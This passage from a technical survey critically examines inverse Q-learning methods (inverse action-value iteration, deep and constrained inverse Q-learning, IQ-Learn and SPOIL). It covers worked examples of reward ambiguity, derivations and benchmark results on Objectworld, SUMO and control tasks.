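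(The original formula has the maximum outside the expectation. With random transitions the maximum of an average can be smaller than the average of the maxima, and the sampled versions of the algorithm estimate the latter. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, put the maximum inside when they restated the method, as the formula above does.)

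The Q-values of the next states are unknown at the start. If every episode ends and no state can recur, the algorithm begins with the last states, where η is log π(a|s). It solves for their rewards, computes their Q-values and moves one step back, so it solves each state's system only once. *NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit et al., 2022) uses a task of this kind, in which a rat holds down a lever and either stays or releases in each 0.2-second interval. Problems with loops have no last state to begin from, so the algorithm sweeps through all the states repeatedly until the rewards stop changing.

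### Does it recover the true reward?

The linear system has infinitely many solutions, so it doesn't support Kalweit and colleagues' claim that the method recovers the true reward in closed form if the data come from the true Boltzmann distribution. Adding the same number c to all n rewards in a state changes the left-hand side of each equation by c − (n − 1)c/(n − 1) = 0. The matrix therefore has rank n − 1, not n, and the solutions are η(s,a) + c(s) for any constant c(s). Kalweit and colleagues prove the matrix's rank in their supplement, where they use it to show that a solution always exists, and suggest finding one with a solver such as least squares.

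Standard least-squares routines deal with such a system by returning the solution with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. Here that is the one whose rewards sum to zero:

r(s,a) = η(s,a) − (1/n) Σ_b η(s,b).

So the solver imposes the zero-average normalization, although no one has argued for it. We can see the consequences in the two-state example, where the expert now follows the hard-max equation, as the method requires, and we know the action probabilities exactly.

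| State and action | Expert's probability | η | Recovered reward | Recovered Q-value | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, x | 0.731 | −0.313 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, y | 0.269 | −1.313 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A, stop | 0.525 | −0.644 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 1 |
| A, go | 0.475 | −1.194 | −0.275 | 0.175 | 0 |

The recovered Q-values reproduce the expert's choices exactly. In A, "go" is worth 0.1 less than "stop", as it should be. But the recovered reward for "go" is only 0.55 below the reward for "stop", instead of 1. The missing 0.45 comes from B, where the zero-average rule lowered both rewards by 0.5. The subtraction in A therefore removes only 0.9 × 0.5 for the value of getting to B, instead of 0.9 × 1, and the other 0.45 stays in the reward for "go". More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

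The method can also get the sign of the reward difference wrong. If x had a true reward of 3, the method would give "go" a reward 0.35 higher than "stop", even though the true reward for "go" is still 1 lower.

The recovered reward differs from the true one by shaping, and it averages zero in every state. The only shaping function that gives this average is minus the value of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The recovered reward is therefore the action's advantage over random behaviour, which is how much better it is to take this action than a random one when all later choices are random. In A, stopping earns 1, while going earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the agent then chooses at random in B. The average is 0.725, so the recovered reward is 0.275 for "stop" and −0.275 for "go". An advantage includes the effect of later rewards, so it is a poor substitute for an immediate reward.

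The minimum-norm choice does have one benefit, which is that it gives an easy proof of convergence. One of the reviewers of Kalweit and colleagues asked whether the repeated sweeps in problems with loops are sure to converge, and remained unsatisfied without a formal theorem. The published answer is that the Bellman update is a contraction, but the reward is also changing from sweep to sweep, so this needs an argument. If each sweep computes the new rewards and Q-values from the same old Q-values, substituting the zero-average reward into the Bellman equation cancels the future value of the chosen action:

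Q_new(s,a) = log π(a|s) − avg_b log π(b|s) + γ avg_b E[max_a′ Q_old(s′,a′) | s, b].

If two Q-functions differ by at most d before a sweep, they differ by at most γd after it. The sweeps therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point, for any policy that gives every action positive probability.

Kalweit and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann distribution over their Q-values equals the expert's policy, whatever that policy is, as long as no probability is zero. They present this as a strength because the assumption then restricts the Q-functions and not the experts. That helps with imitation, but for inferring the reward it again means that we can't use the quality of the fit to detect a wrong model of the expert. A soft expert with the same true rewards goes 54.5% of the time, and the method matches that too, with a gap of −0.27 between the recovered rewards. The conclusion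 of the 2020 paper lists soft Q-learning as future work.

Zhu and colleagues describe the same method as maximum likelihood estimation. It chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, subject to the Boltzmann rule and the hard-max Bellman equation. Changing a state's free constant does not change the likelihood.

### Replacing the model with counts

Inverse action-value iteration requires the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. Tabular inverse Q-learning estimates both from recorded transitions. It estimates the policy by dividing the number of times the expert took action a in state s by the number of visits to s.

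The dynamics are more awkward. The equation for r(s,a) compares a with every other action, but a single transition shows only where a led. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate table for the part of each Q-value that comes after the immediate reward, the "shifted" Q-function:

Q^Sh(s,a) = γ E[max_a′ Q(s′,a′)].

For each transition (s, a, s′), the algorithm moves Q^Sh(s,a) a small step towards γ max Q(s′,a′). It then computes η as log π(a|s) − Q^Sh(s,a) for every action in s. Next, it moves r(s,a) towards the right-hand side of the linear equation, and then Q(s,a) towards r(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′). The tables for Q^Sh, r and Q each have their own learning rate.

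With a fixed dataset, one can count all the actions before the updates begin instead of during them. Kalweit and colleagues found that this made little difference in their tests.

Unlike the model-based version, the sampled version doesn't use a least-squares solver, so its constants depend on the tables' starting values and on how often each entry is updated. Each update changes only the reward of the action the expert took. In B, x receives 73.1% of the updates. If all the tables start at zero and the steps are small, x therefore absorbs 73.1% of the gap between the two actions, so its reward settles near 0.731 and that of y near −0.269. The gap between "go" and "stop" then becomes −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.731 = −0.76, compared with −0.55 in the model-based version. The two algorithms imply the same expert behaviour but recover different rewards, and other starting values would give yet another reward.

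### Neural networks on a fixed batch

Tables don't work when the state is a list of positions and speeds. The deep version replaces them with four networks: a classifier that predicts the expert's action, and one network each for r, Q and Q^Sh. The last three also have target networks, which are copies updated slowly to keep the training targets stable.

A prime on a network's name marks its slow copy. Each iteration draws a small batch of transitions from the dataset and then does the following.

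1. Fit Q^Sh(s,a) to γ max_a′ Q′(s′,a′) by least squares.
2. Fit the classifier to the recorded actions by cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and read off log π for every action.
3. Compute η for every action from log π and the slow copy of Q^Sh.
4. Fit r(s,a) to η(s,a) plus the average of r′(s,b) − η(s,b) over the other actions.
5. Fit Q(s,a) to r′(s,a) + γ max_a′ Q′(s′,a′).
6. Move the slow copies a little towards the originals.

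Training the classifier is behavioural cloning, so the deep algorithm includes that simpler method. The other three networks are needed only to turn the cloned policy into a reward and values. Step 1 trains Q^Sh only on actions the expert took, but step 3 also uses its output for all the other actions.

Actions that the expert never takes also bring back the problem of infinite Q-gaps, as one reviewer pointed out. In the tabular case, Kalweit and colleagues add a small ε to probabilities of zero. In the deep case, they clip the log-probabilities and update only actions whose estimated probability exceeds ε. This keeps the numbers finite, but ε determines them. Take an expert in the two-state example who always stops in A and always picks x in B. With ε = 0.001, inverse action-value iteration makes the reward for "go" about 10 lower than the reward for "stop". With ε = 0.000001, the difference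 is about 20. Both rewards lead to the right decisions, but neither measures how much better stopping is.

### The Objectworld tests

Kalweit and colleagues used the Objectworld benchmark, which Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Objectworld is a square grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. A cell has a positive reward if it is near objects of two particular colours, a negative reward if it is near only the first colour, and zero reward otherwise. The other colours do not affect the reward.

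The score is the expected value difference (EVD), also from Levine and colleagues. It is the expected return of the true policy minus that of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, both measured under the true reward. A perfect score is zero. Levine and colleagues used deterministic optimal policies, while Kalweit and colleagues used stochastic ones because their expert is stochastic.

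The main test used a grid with 32 × 32 cells and 50 objects. The dataset held 1.7 million transitions, about 1,700 for each cell, and its action distribution matched the true Boltzmann expert's. The baselines were two forms of maximum-entropy IRL, which makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward and adjusts the reward until the expected visits to each state match the expert's. This method requires planning after every adjustment, which one baseline did in full and the other limited to a single step. Another test used a greedy expert, who always takes the best action.

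| Method | EVD, Boltzmann expert | Runtime | EVD, greedy expert | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration | 0.09 | 1.77 min | 0.22 | 0.04 h |
| Tabular inverse Q-learning | 1.47 | 21.06 min | 0.22 | 0.7 h |
| Maximum entropy, full planning | 11.58 | 8.08 h | 2.8 | 5.18 h |
| Maximum entropy, one planning step | 4.33 | 12.2 h | 2.96 | 5.94 h |

With the Boltzmann expert, inverse action-value iteration was about 270 times as fast as the baseline with full planning, because it never has to plan for a provisional reward. Cutting the baseline's planning to one step shortened each iteration but required so many more iterations that the total time increased.

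The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A reviewer complained that the Boltzmann expert fits the new method's assumptions but not those of maximum entropy. The greedy test partly addresses this complaint, because the baselines did much better there but still trailed. In both tests, however, the maximum-entropy baselines could only represent rewards that are linear in the features, and Objectworld's true reward is nonlinear. Levine and colleagues had already found that this restriction limited the accuracy of maximum-entropy IRL on the benchmark.

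More important, the EVD is a score for policies, so any reward that differs from the true one only by shaping gets a perfect zero. With the Boltzmann expert, one such reward is log π(a|s) minus its largest value in the same state. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, so the future adds nothing to any Q-value, and computing this reward requires no inference about the future. With about 1,700 observations per cell, a policy that copied the expert's action frequencies could have scored close to zero. The comparison doesn't include that baseline, so it cannot show that the method for recovering the reward contributed anything to the result.

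The recovered reward also differed from the true one, at least if the solver returned the minimum-norm solution. The true reward in Objectworld depends only on the cell, so all five actions in a cell have the same reward, which is positive in some cells and negative in others. The minimum-norm rewards average zero over the five actions in every cell, so they can match the true reward only where it is zero.

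Levine and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the learned reward to new random maps with the same colours. This test does not work for a reward stored as a table, because the table has no entries for a new map. Kalweit and colleagues reported scores only for the map they trained on.

They also varied the number of demonstrations from 8 to 512 paths of eight steps each. Deep maximum-entropy IRL, which uses a neural network for the reward, did very well from 8 to 256 paths, but its results varied widely between runs and its error rose sharply at 512. The inverse Q-learning methods outperformed both maximum-entropy methods only above 256 paths. This is expected with tables, since 256 paths contain just two recorded choices per cell on average, and a table can't transfer what the expert did near one red object to the cells around another.

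Kalweit and colleagues included the deep version in the same comparison, but they gave it the true action distribution and used networks only for the rewards and values. They therefore did not test the classifier in Objectworld, although everything else in the deep algorithm depends on it.

In later work on animals whose goals change, Zhu and colleagues compared inverse action-value iteration with maximum-entropy IRL on a 5 × 5 grid. Inverse action-value iteration predicted held-out actions better, even with a single fixed reward. They suggest that solving linear equations avoids the approximation error of fitting parameters. Another possible reason is that their maximum-entropy model assigns rewards to locations, whereas inverse action-value iteration has a free reward for every action in every location. This lets it match any policy, which a state-only reward cannot do. The *NeuRL* paper's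 check on its reward is limited in the same way, because every reward in the shaping family would have produced the match it reports between the rats' actual and reconstructed release times.

### Adding constraints

Cloning would be enough to copy a driver on the same road, but a reward is useful when the copy has to obey a rule the driver ignored. Constrained inverse Q-learning first infers the reward from the unconstrained demonstrations, as before. It then learns an additional Q-function for an agent with the same reward but fewer permitted actions.

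Each constraint is a function c(s,a) with a threshold β, and an action is safe in s if c(s,a) ≤ β. Let S(s) be the set of actions that satisfy all the constraints. The constrained Q-function obeys

Q^C(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max_{a′ ∈ S(s′)} Q^C(s′,a′)],

and at each step the agent takes the safe action with the highest Q^C. The deep version adds one more network and one more least-squares fit to the list above.

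Learning an ordinary Q-function and forbidding unsafe actions only when the agent acts is simpler than constraining training, but it can lead to a lower return. In an example from *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020), one road leads to a return of 3 through an unsafe state, with a safe exit worth 1, and another road is safe and leads to 2. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning takes the first road to reach the 3, but the rule then blocks the unsafe state and leaves only the 1. If the maximum during training covers only safe actions, the first road is valued at 1 and the agent takes the second. In the paper's lane-change simulations with a known reward, the agent that applied the rules only when acting never changed lanes.

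The ambiguity of the reward does less harm here than when the dynamics change. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, including those that obey the rules, and forbidding an action doesn't change the dynamics of the remaining actions. Suppose a rule forbids x in B. Under the recovered rewards in the table above, going and then taking y returns −0.275 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.725, which is exactly 1 less than stopping, as it is under the true rewards.

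### Lane changes in a traffic simulator

Kalweit and colleagues tested the constrained version in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a three-lane highway 1,000 metres long. The agent could keep its lane or move one lane left or right, while SUMO's controllers handled speed and collision avoidance. The demonstrations came from a Q-learning agent trained on 500,000 samples with a known reward for driving smoothly and close to a desired speed. The demonstrator did not have to keep right, but the imitator had to follow a version of the German keep-right rule, under which a driver moves right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds.

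The constrained imitator trained on 50,000 samples from the demonstrator. In 20 scenarios at each of 13 traffic densities, and over five training runs, it drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator and never broke the keep-right rule. It also did well with 1,000 samples, or about half an hour of driving, and the paper bases its headline claim of learning from 30 minutes of demonstrations on that smaller run. At the same rate, the 50,000 samples used for the main result amount to about 25 hours.

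Kalweit and colleagues also trained an agent on the true reward, with the same constraints, data and number of iterations, and it did much worse than the agent trained on the learned reward. They take this as a sign of how useful the learned reward is, and suggest that it speeds up learning because it already contains long-term information. That explanation fits the calculation above, where the recovered reward was an advantage. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim to have recovered the true reward, because an agent trained on an accurate copy of the true reward should have done just as badly.

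### What does the guarantee presuppose?

The agent commits no violations because it can choose only from the safe set, so it cannot break a rule that defines the set, however badly it has learned. The result is therefore only as good as the set. A person has to write down the constraints in advance, since the algorithm does not infer them from the demonstrations. Choosing them involves judgement. For example, the gap in the keep-right rule is 10 seconds in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* and 20 seconds in the inverse paper.

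The agent must also be able to compute the safe set for its current state and, during training, for every next state in the data. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, the safety check predicts other cars' movements with a standard model of driver behaviour that assumes constant speeds. Safety is guaranteed only if the other cars move as predicted, so an action from the safe set may still be dangerous if a driver brakes unexpectedly.

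Every state must have at least one safe action, or the maximum is taken over an empty set. The lane-change task meets this condition by treating driving straight as always safe. Safety takes priority over the keep-right rule, which therefore has an exception for lane changes that the safety check forbids. Rules that span several steps, such as a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds, are weaker still, because the agent checks them against a learned forecast of its own behaviour.

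This doesn't guarantee that the agent will drive well within the rules. The demonstrator had no reason to keep right, so its data may contain few examples of the situations in which a rule-abiding driver spends most of the time. Q^C can be badly wrong in those situations even if the agent never breaks a rule. In the German scenario of the highway test, all the other vehicles also kept right, so the dynamics changed as well as the permitted actions. When the dynamics change, rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different driving. The small loss of speed suggests that the effect was mild on this highway, but it doesn't show that the method recovered the right reward.

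## How does inverse soft-Q learning work without access to the environment?

Deep inverse Q-learning clones the expert's policy and then needs three more networks to turn it into a reward. Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a single Q-network and computes both the policy and the reward from it. On a fixed dataset, its loss is the behavioural-cloning loss plus a penalty on the implied reward, although the derivation starts with a joint search over rewards and policies.

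### The search over rewards and policies

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the expert compares as well as possible with every other policy:

max_r min_π E_ρE[r(s,a)] − E_ρπ[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

Here ρE and ρπ are the occupancy measures of the expert and of a candidate policy π. The candidate's discounted entropy is H(π) = E_ρπ[−log π(a|s)], and ψ is a convex penalty on the reward. For a given reward, the inner minimization finds the soft-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward plus entropy. The outer maximization then adjusts the reward to raise the expert's expected reward relative to that policy's, subject to the penalty ψ.

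If ψ is zero, the objective can't exceed −H(πE), because the expert is one of the candidate policies. A reward reaches this bound exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for it. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore solve the problem equally well, and only ψ can distinguish between them.

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains the reward and the policy against each other to avoid planning from scratch for every trial reward. This training is often unstable, and estimating E_ρπ[r] requires running the policy in the environment.

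Garg and colleagues restrict ψ to penalties averaged over the expert's states and actions, so the demonstrations are enough to compute it. The expert's reward and the penalty then combine into one term, E_ρE[φ(r)], where φ is a concave function. For the chi-squared penalty, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α).

### Searching over Q instead

For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so we can replace r in the objective with Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)]. As before, V^π(s) is the expected Q-value under π plus the entropy of the choice. This substitution simplifies the part of the objective that depended on the learner's behaviour:

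E_ρπ[r] + H(π) = E_ρπ[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γV^π(s′)]

= E_ρπ[V^π(s) − γV^π(s′)]

= (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

The second line averages Q − log π over the actions that π takes, which gives V^π by definition. The last line is a telescoping sum. Written out over time, the occupancy measure gives

(1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t E[V^π(s_t) − γV^π(s_{t+1})],

and the term subtracted at each step cancels the term added at the next one. Only the value of the initial state s₀ is left. The objective becomes

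J(π,Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

Nothing in it requires samples of the learner's behaviour any more.

The inner minimization over policies now has a closed-form solution, because the Boltzmann policy for Q, written π_Q, gives every state its highest possible value, the soft value V(s). Any other policy falls short by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_Q:

V^π(s) = V(s) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_Q(·|s)).

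Values enter J with a minus sign in both places, so if φ never decreases, the policy that maximizes them in every state also minimizes J. Substituting it leaves a problem in Q alone:

max_Q E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

The soft value is a log-sum-exp, which is convex in Q, and it enters the objective with a minus sign, so the objective is concave if φ is concave and never decreases. The chi-squared φ does not meet this condition, because it rises only until the implied reward reaches 2α and then falls. Garg and colleagues show that there is still a unique saddle point. For any fixed policy, the best reward satisfies φ′(r) = ρπ/ρE. This ratio can't be negative, so the solution never has a reward above 2α. But the objective may not be concave at Q-functions that imply larger rewards. It is also not concave in a neural network's weights, so the proof does not guarantee that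 training a network will find the maximum.

### Estimating the initial value from expert transitions

The remaining objective needs the average soft value of the initial states. Garg and colleagues averaged over the initial states in the offline dataset and found that the network overfitted, because the second term then acts only on the values of a few initial states.

Instead, they use the telescoping identity a second time. The cancellation does not depend on which policy produced the states, because V is a function of the state alone. For any valid occupancy measure μ,

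E_μ[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

We can therefore use the expert's occupancy as μ and estimate the learner's initial value from the expert's transitions. The estimate then uses all the states in the demonstrations, not just the initial ones.

The identity is exact if the data have the correct initial states, weight step t by γ^t, and follow each episode to its end. Recorded trajectories often violate the last two conditions. If a recording stops after T steps, the discounted sum gives

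(1 − γ) (V(s₀) − γ^T V(s_T)),

so the value of the last state is left over. With γ = 0.99, the leftover has a weight of 0.37 after 100 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. Episodes that really end cause no error, because the value afterwards is zero. An episode cut off by a time limit is different, and code that treats the cut-off as an ending wrongly sets the value of s_T to zero.

Sampling all the steps of a trajectory with equal probability, as is common in training, removes the discount weights. The average of V(s) − γV(s′) is then

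(1 − γ) × (average of V over the T visited states) + γ(V(s₀) − V(s_T))/T.

For a long trajectory, the second part is small, and the estimate approaches (1 − γ) times the value of a typical state instead of an initial state. If the expert's behaviour has settled into a steady pattern, the estimate still corresponds to a valid discounted occupancy for an agent that starts in a random state from that pattern.

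The two-state example shows the size of these errors. Per episode, and leaving out the common factor 1 − γ, the correct total is V(A) = 1.788. With discounted weights, B contributes 0.9 × 0.545 × 1.313 = 0.644 and A contributes 1.788 − 0.644 = 1.144, which add up to 1.788. If visits to B are counted without the discount, the total is 1.860. If the recording stops after the first decision, it is 1.144.

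Thinning the data does no harm on average if each remaining state-action pair keeps its own next state and the retained steps are a representative sample. If s′ were instead the next *retained* state, 20 steps later, the equation would have to discount its value by γ²⁰ and include the rewards from the skipped steps.

### The offline loss is behavioural cloning plus a penalty

Substituting the expert-transition estimate into the objective cancels the next-state values everywhere except in the penalty:

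E_ρE[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_ρE[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)].

With the chi-squared penalty and a change of sign, the offline problem is to minimize

−E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²],

with both averages over recorded transitions.

Because the Boltzmann policy is π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), the first term is −E[log π_Q(a|s)], the loss that behavioural cloning minimizes. Kang splits this loss into the average divergence KL(πE ‖ π_Q) and the expert's entropy. The entropy doesn't depend on Q, so the loss is smallest when the Boltzmann policy matches the expert. According to the documentation of econirl, a software package for estimating rewards from choices, setting the penalty weight to zero turns IQ-Learn into a pure likelihood method.

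This also makes truncated or equally weighted trajectories less harmful, because the likelihood term is still a likelihood under any weights. If there is no penalty and the network is flexible enough, the best Q-function matches the expert in every recorded state regardless of the weights. Otherwise, the weights determine which states it fits most closely. Minimizing the loss then no longer solves the original max-min problem for the stated initial states, but the loss is still usable.

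Keeping the term (1 − γ)V(s₀) on truncated, discounted data means maximizing the log-likelihood minus (1 − γ)γ^T V(s_T). Lowering the last state's value improves this objective regardless of what the expert did, and only the penalty limits how far that value falls.

The dynamics enter the offline loss only through the penalty, and reward shaping leaves the likelihood term unchanged. Kang proves that shaping also leaves the unpenalized objective unchanged before the offline simplification. IQ-Learn starts from the soft Bellman equation and a theorem about unique saddle points, but the saddle point is unique because the objective penalizes large rewards, not because of the expert's behavior.

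The penalty in the derivation squares Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], but the offline loss above squares an estimate of it from a single next state. This adds γ² times the variance of V(s′), a double-sampling bias that disappears when transitions are deterministic.

Garg and colleagues point out that the offline loss has the same form as conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method, with all rewards set to zero. CQL trains the Q-function to satisfy the Bellman equation while penalizing high values for actions absent from the data. In IQ-Learn, the likelihood term raises the recorded action's value relative to those of other actions, and the penalty is the squared Bellman error for a reward of zero. IQ-Learn treats the remaining Bellman error as the reward.

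### The algorithm and the reward it returns

When the set of actions is finite, offline IQ-Learn trains a single network that takes a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. Each training step has four parts.

1. Draw a small batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the demonstrations.
2. Compute Q(s,a), V(s) and V(s′) with the same network, using zero for V(s′) if the episode has ended.
3. Average −(Q(s,a) − V(s)) + (1/4α)(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))² over the batch.
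4. Change the network's weights to reduce this average.

Garg and colleagues used no target network in their offline experiments, because it gave no visible improvement and slowed training. After training, the policy is the Boltzmann policy for Q, and the reward of a transition is

r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Averaging over next states gives the implied reward r(s,a). For a transition outside the dataset, the formula needs a next state from the environment or from a model of it.

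The reward recovered for a single transition can be misleading when the outcome is random. Suppose that "go" in the example has a reward of 0 and leads to B half the time, and otherwise ends the episode. Its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.313 = 0.591. The formula gives −0.591 if the agent reaches B and +0.591 if it does not, so the better outcome gets the lower reward. Only the average, 0, matches the actual reward. For a given action, the recovered reward varies between next states only because the formula subtracts their values. Garg and colleagues list the recovered reward's dependence on the dynamics as a limitation that prevents simple transfer to other environments.

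If the actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint torques, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. The actor-critic variant therefore trains a second network for the policy and estimates V^π(s) from a sampled action as Q(s,a) − log π(a|s). It alternates between improving Q with the policy fixed and moving the policy towards the Boltzmann policy for the current Q. The policy update comes from soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

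The implied reward is correct only if the policy network π matches π_Q. V^π is lower than V by the divergence between π and π_Q, so a policy that lags behind Q raises the implied reward by γ times the expected divergence at the next state. The first term of the loss, now Q(s,a) − V^π(s), equals log π_Q(a|s) plus the divergence at s, rather than the log-likelihood alone. The Q-update can therefore reduce the loss by moving π_Q away from the current policy. The policy update corrects this by moving π toward π_Q.

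ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns Q-functions from demonstrations, updates the policy along the gradient of an adversarial objective. Garg and colleagues argue that this update can move the policy away from the solution when the implied reward is outside the region where φ increases, whereas the soft actor-critic update always moves the policy towards π_Q.

### What did the offline tests show?

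Garg and colleagues tested the offline version on three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They trained deep Q-network (DQN) agents on the true rewards to serve as experts. They then drew 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories from a pool of 1,000 and kept only every 20th step in CartPole and Acrobot, and every 5th step in LunarLander. They trained each policy to convergence and ran it for 300 episodes in the simulator, repeating the whole procedure with 10 random seeds.

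The four baselines were behavioural cloning, ValueDICE, energy-based distribution matching (EDM) and AVRIL. EDM adds a model of the states that the expert visits, and AVRIL estimates a probability distribution over rewards together with a policy. IQ-Learn outperformed all four on every task. With a single trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

These are good results for imitation from very little data, but they are less informative about why the method works. The likelihood term is behavioural cloning, so any benefit over cloning must come from the penalty or from details of training. Kang cites Li and colleagues (2022), who attributed the improvements of offline versions of GAIL, including ValueDICE, over strong cloning baselines entirely to differences in architecture and regularization. Tuning also matters, since Garg and colleagues found that the best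 entropy coefficient (the temperature) was 0.01 or 0.001 depending on the task. Someone with only demonstrations can't choose between these settings by comparing returns.

To test whether using the dynamics helps, Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on one CartPole trajectory with γ = 0.99 and with γ = 0. Training was stable with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0 it was unstable and the agent's returns fell sharply over time. They concluded that the dynamics stabilize learning. But setting γ to zero also changes the penalty from (Q(s,a) − γV(s′))² to Q(s,a)². In a problem that never ends, adding 10 to every Q-value raises the implied rewards by 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and by 10 at γ = 0. The two runs therefore differ in how strongly they penalize the overall level of Q as well as in their use of next states, and the test covers only one task with one trajectory.

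The benefit of dynamics is clearest in a three-state problem where IQ-Learn could use the environment. The demonstration never visits the third state, although the expert's own action can lead there. Behavioural cloning learned the wrong action in that state and earned about 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn with environment access earned 100. The offline loss could not have learned the right action from the same demonstration, because neither of its terms includes the value of a state that the trajectory never reaches.

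IQ-Learn mostly failed offline when the learner's situation differed from the expert's, although Garg and colleagues describe it as robust to such changes. When they moved the spacecraft's starting position in LunarLander to the top left corner, the offline agent typically flew off the screen. An agent trained with environment access first moved back to the centre and then landed, with an average return of 250. They also tested a robot arm reaching for a target whose position changes between episodes, a task on which the expert's average return was about 990.

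| Demonstrations | Return, offline | Return, with environment access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.4 | 271.3 |
| 5 | 120.1 | 485.1 |
| 10 | 210.6 | 545.0 |
| 20 | 325.0 | 734.9 |

IQ-Learn's best-known results also used the environment. With one demonstration, it achieved near-expert returns on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and with 20 demonstrations, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods on Atari games. In this online version, half of each training batch comes from the learner's own attempts, and the simplification that produces the offline loss does not apply. The results therefore don't show how well IQ-Learn works with a fixed dataset. The paper also reports correlations between learned and true rewards, which measure accuracy in simulated tasks but don't show whether demonstrations determine the reward.

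### SPOIL: a guarantee for the policy

Garg's proofs concern the saddle point of the exact objective and do not bound how well the policy performs after training on a limited number of demonstrations. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) proved such bounds for their algorithm, saddle-point offline imitation learning (SPOIL). They believe these are the first for a method that learns action-values directly from expert data.

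It relies on another use of the telescoping identity. In this subsection, let Q^π and V^π be the ordinary values of a policy under the true reward, without entropy bonuses. Averaging the Bellman equation over the expert's occupancy gives

E_ρE[r] = E_ρE[Q^π(s,a) − γV^π(s′)] = E_ρE[Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)] + (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

The left-hand side is the expert's normalized return (the expected return times 1 − γ), and the last term is the learner's. So the difference between them is the average advantage of the expert's actions over the learner's in the states the expert visits, if the learner chooses every action after that.

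We don't know Q^π, because we don't know the reward. However, if a set of functions certainly contains Q^π, the gap can't be larger than the worst case over that set. SPOIL therefore looks for a policy that makes the following quantity small for every Q in the set:

L(π,Q) = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) Q(s,b)].

IQ-Learn's objective reduces to the same L when the entropy and the reward penalty are removed, but IQ-Learn and SPOIL solve for the variables in a different order. IQ-Learn finds the best policy for each Q and then maximizes over Q, while SPOIL finds the worst Q for each policy and then improves the policy. Without entropy, IQ-Learn would maximize E[Q(s,a) − max_b Q(s,b)], which is never positive and reaches its maximum of zero when Q is zero everywhere. IQ-Learn needs its regularization because a Q-function of zero gives no basis for choosing a policy.

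SPOIL begins with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps K times:

- find the Q_k in the set that maximizes L(π_k,Q) on the demonstrations;
- multiply each action's probability by exp(ηQ_k(s,a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

The algorithm returns one of the K policies, picked at random. If the Q-functions are linear in d known features, the first step, finding the worst Q, needs no numerical search. The algorithm averages the features of the expert's actions and subtracts the average for the learner's actions in the same states. The worst Q points in the direction of this difference. The policy depends only on the running sum of these directions, so the algorithm needs to store only d numbers.

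### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption, which concerns the environment, is that the chosen set contains every policy's Q-function under the true reward, not just the expert's. In the linear case, each of these Q-functions must be a weighted sum of the known features. The analysis also assumes that the data are independent samples from the expert's discounted occupancy. It assumes nothing about how the expert behaves, so the expert may be irrational or change behaviour over time, whereas IQ-Learn's interpretation of the reward assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert.

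The error has two sources. Running the policy updates for a limited number of rounds costs at most √(2 log A / K)/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions. The other source is the difference between L on the demonstrations and its true average. In the linear case, keeping the expected shortfall in normalized return below 5ε takes about

d / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

samples, up to constants and logarithms. With d = 7, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is already 700 million. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the required data grow with the number of features than for planning an experiment.

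For general sets of Q-functions, Moulin and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². A sum of linear functions is still described by d numbers, but a sum of K neural networks is more complicated than any one of them, so the range of policies the algorithm can produce grows with K. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact worst Q in every round, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. Moulin and colleagues leave open whether the rate can be improved, and they are not optimistic about weaker assumptions, such as requiring only that the set contain the expert's Q-function.

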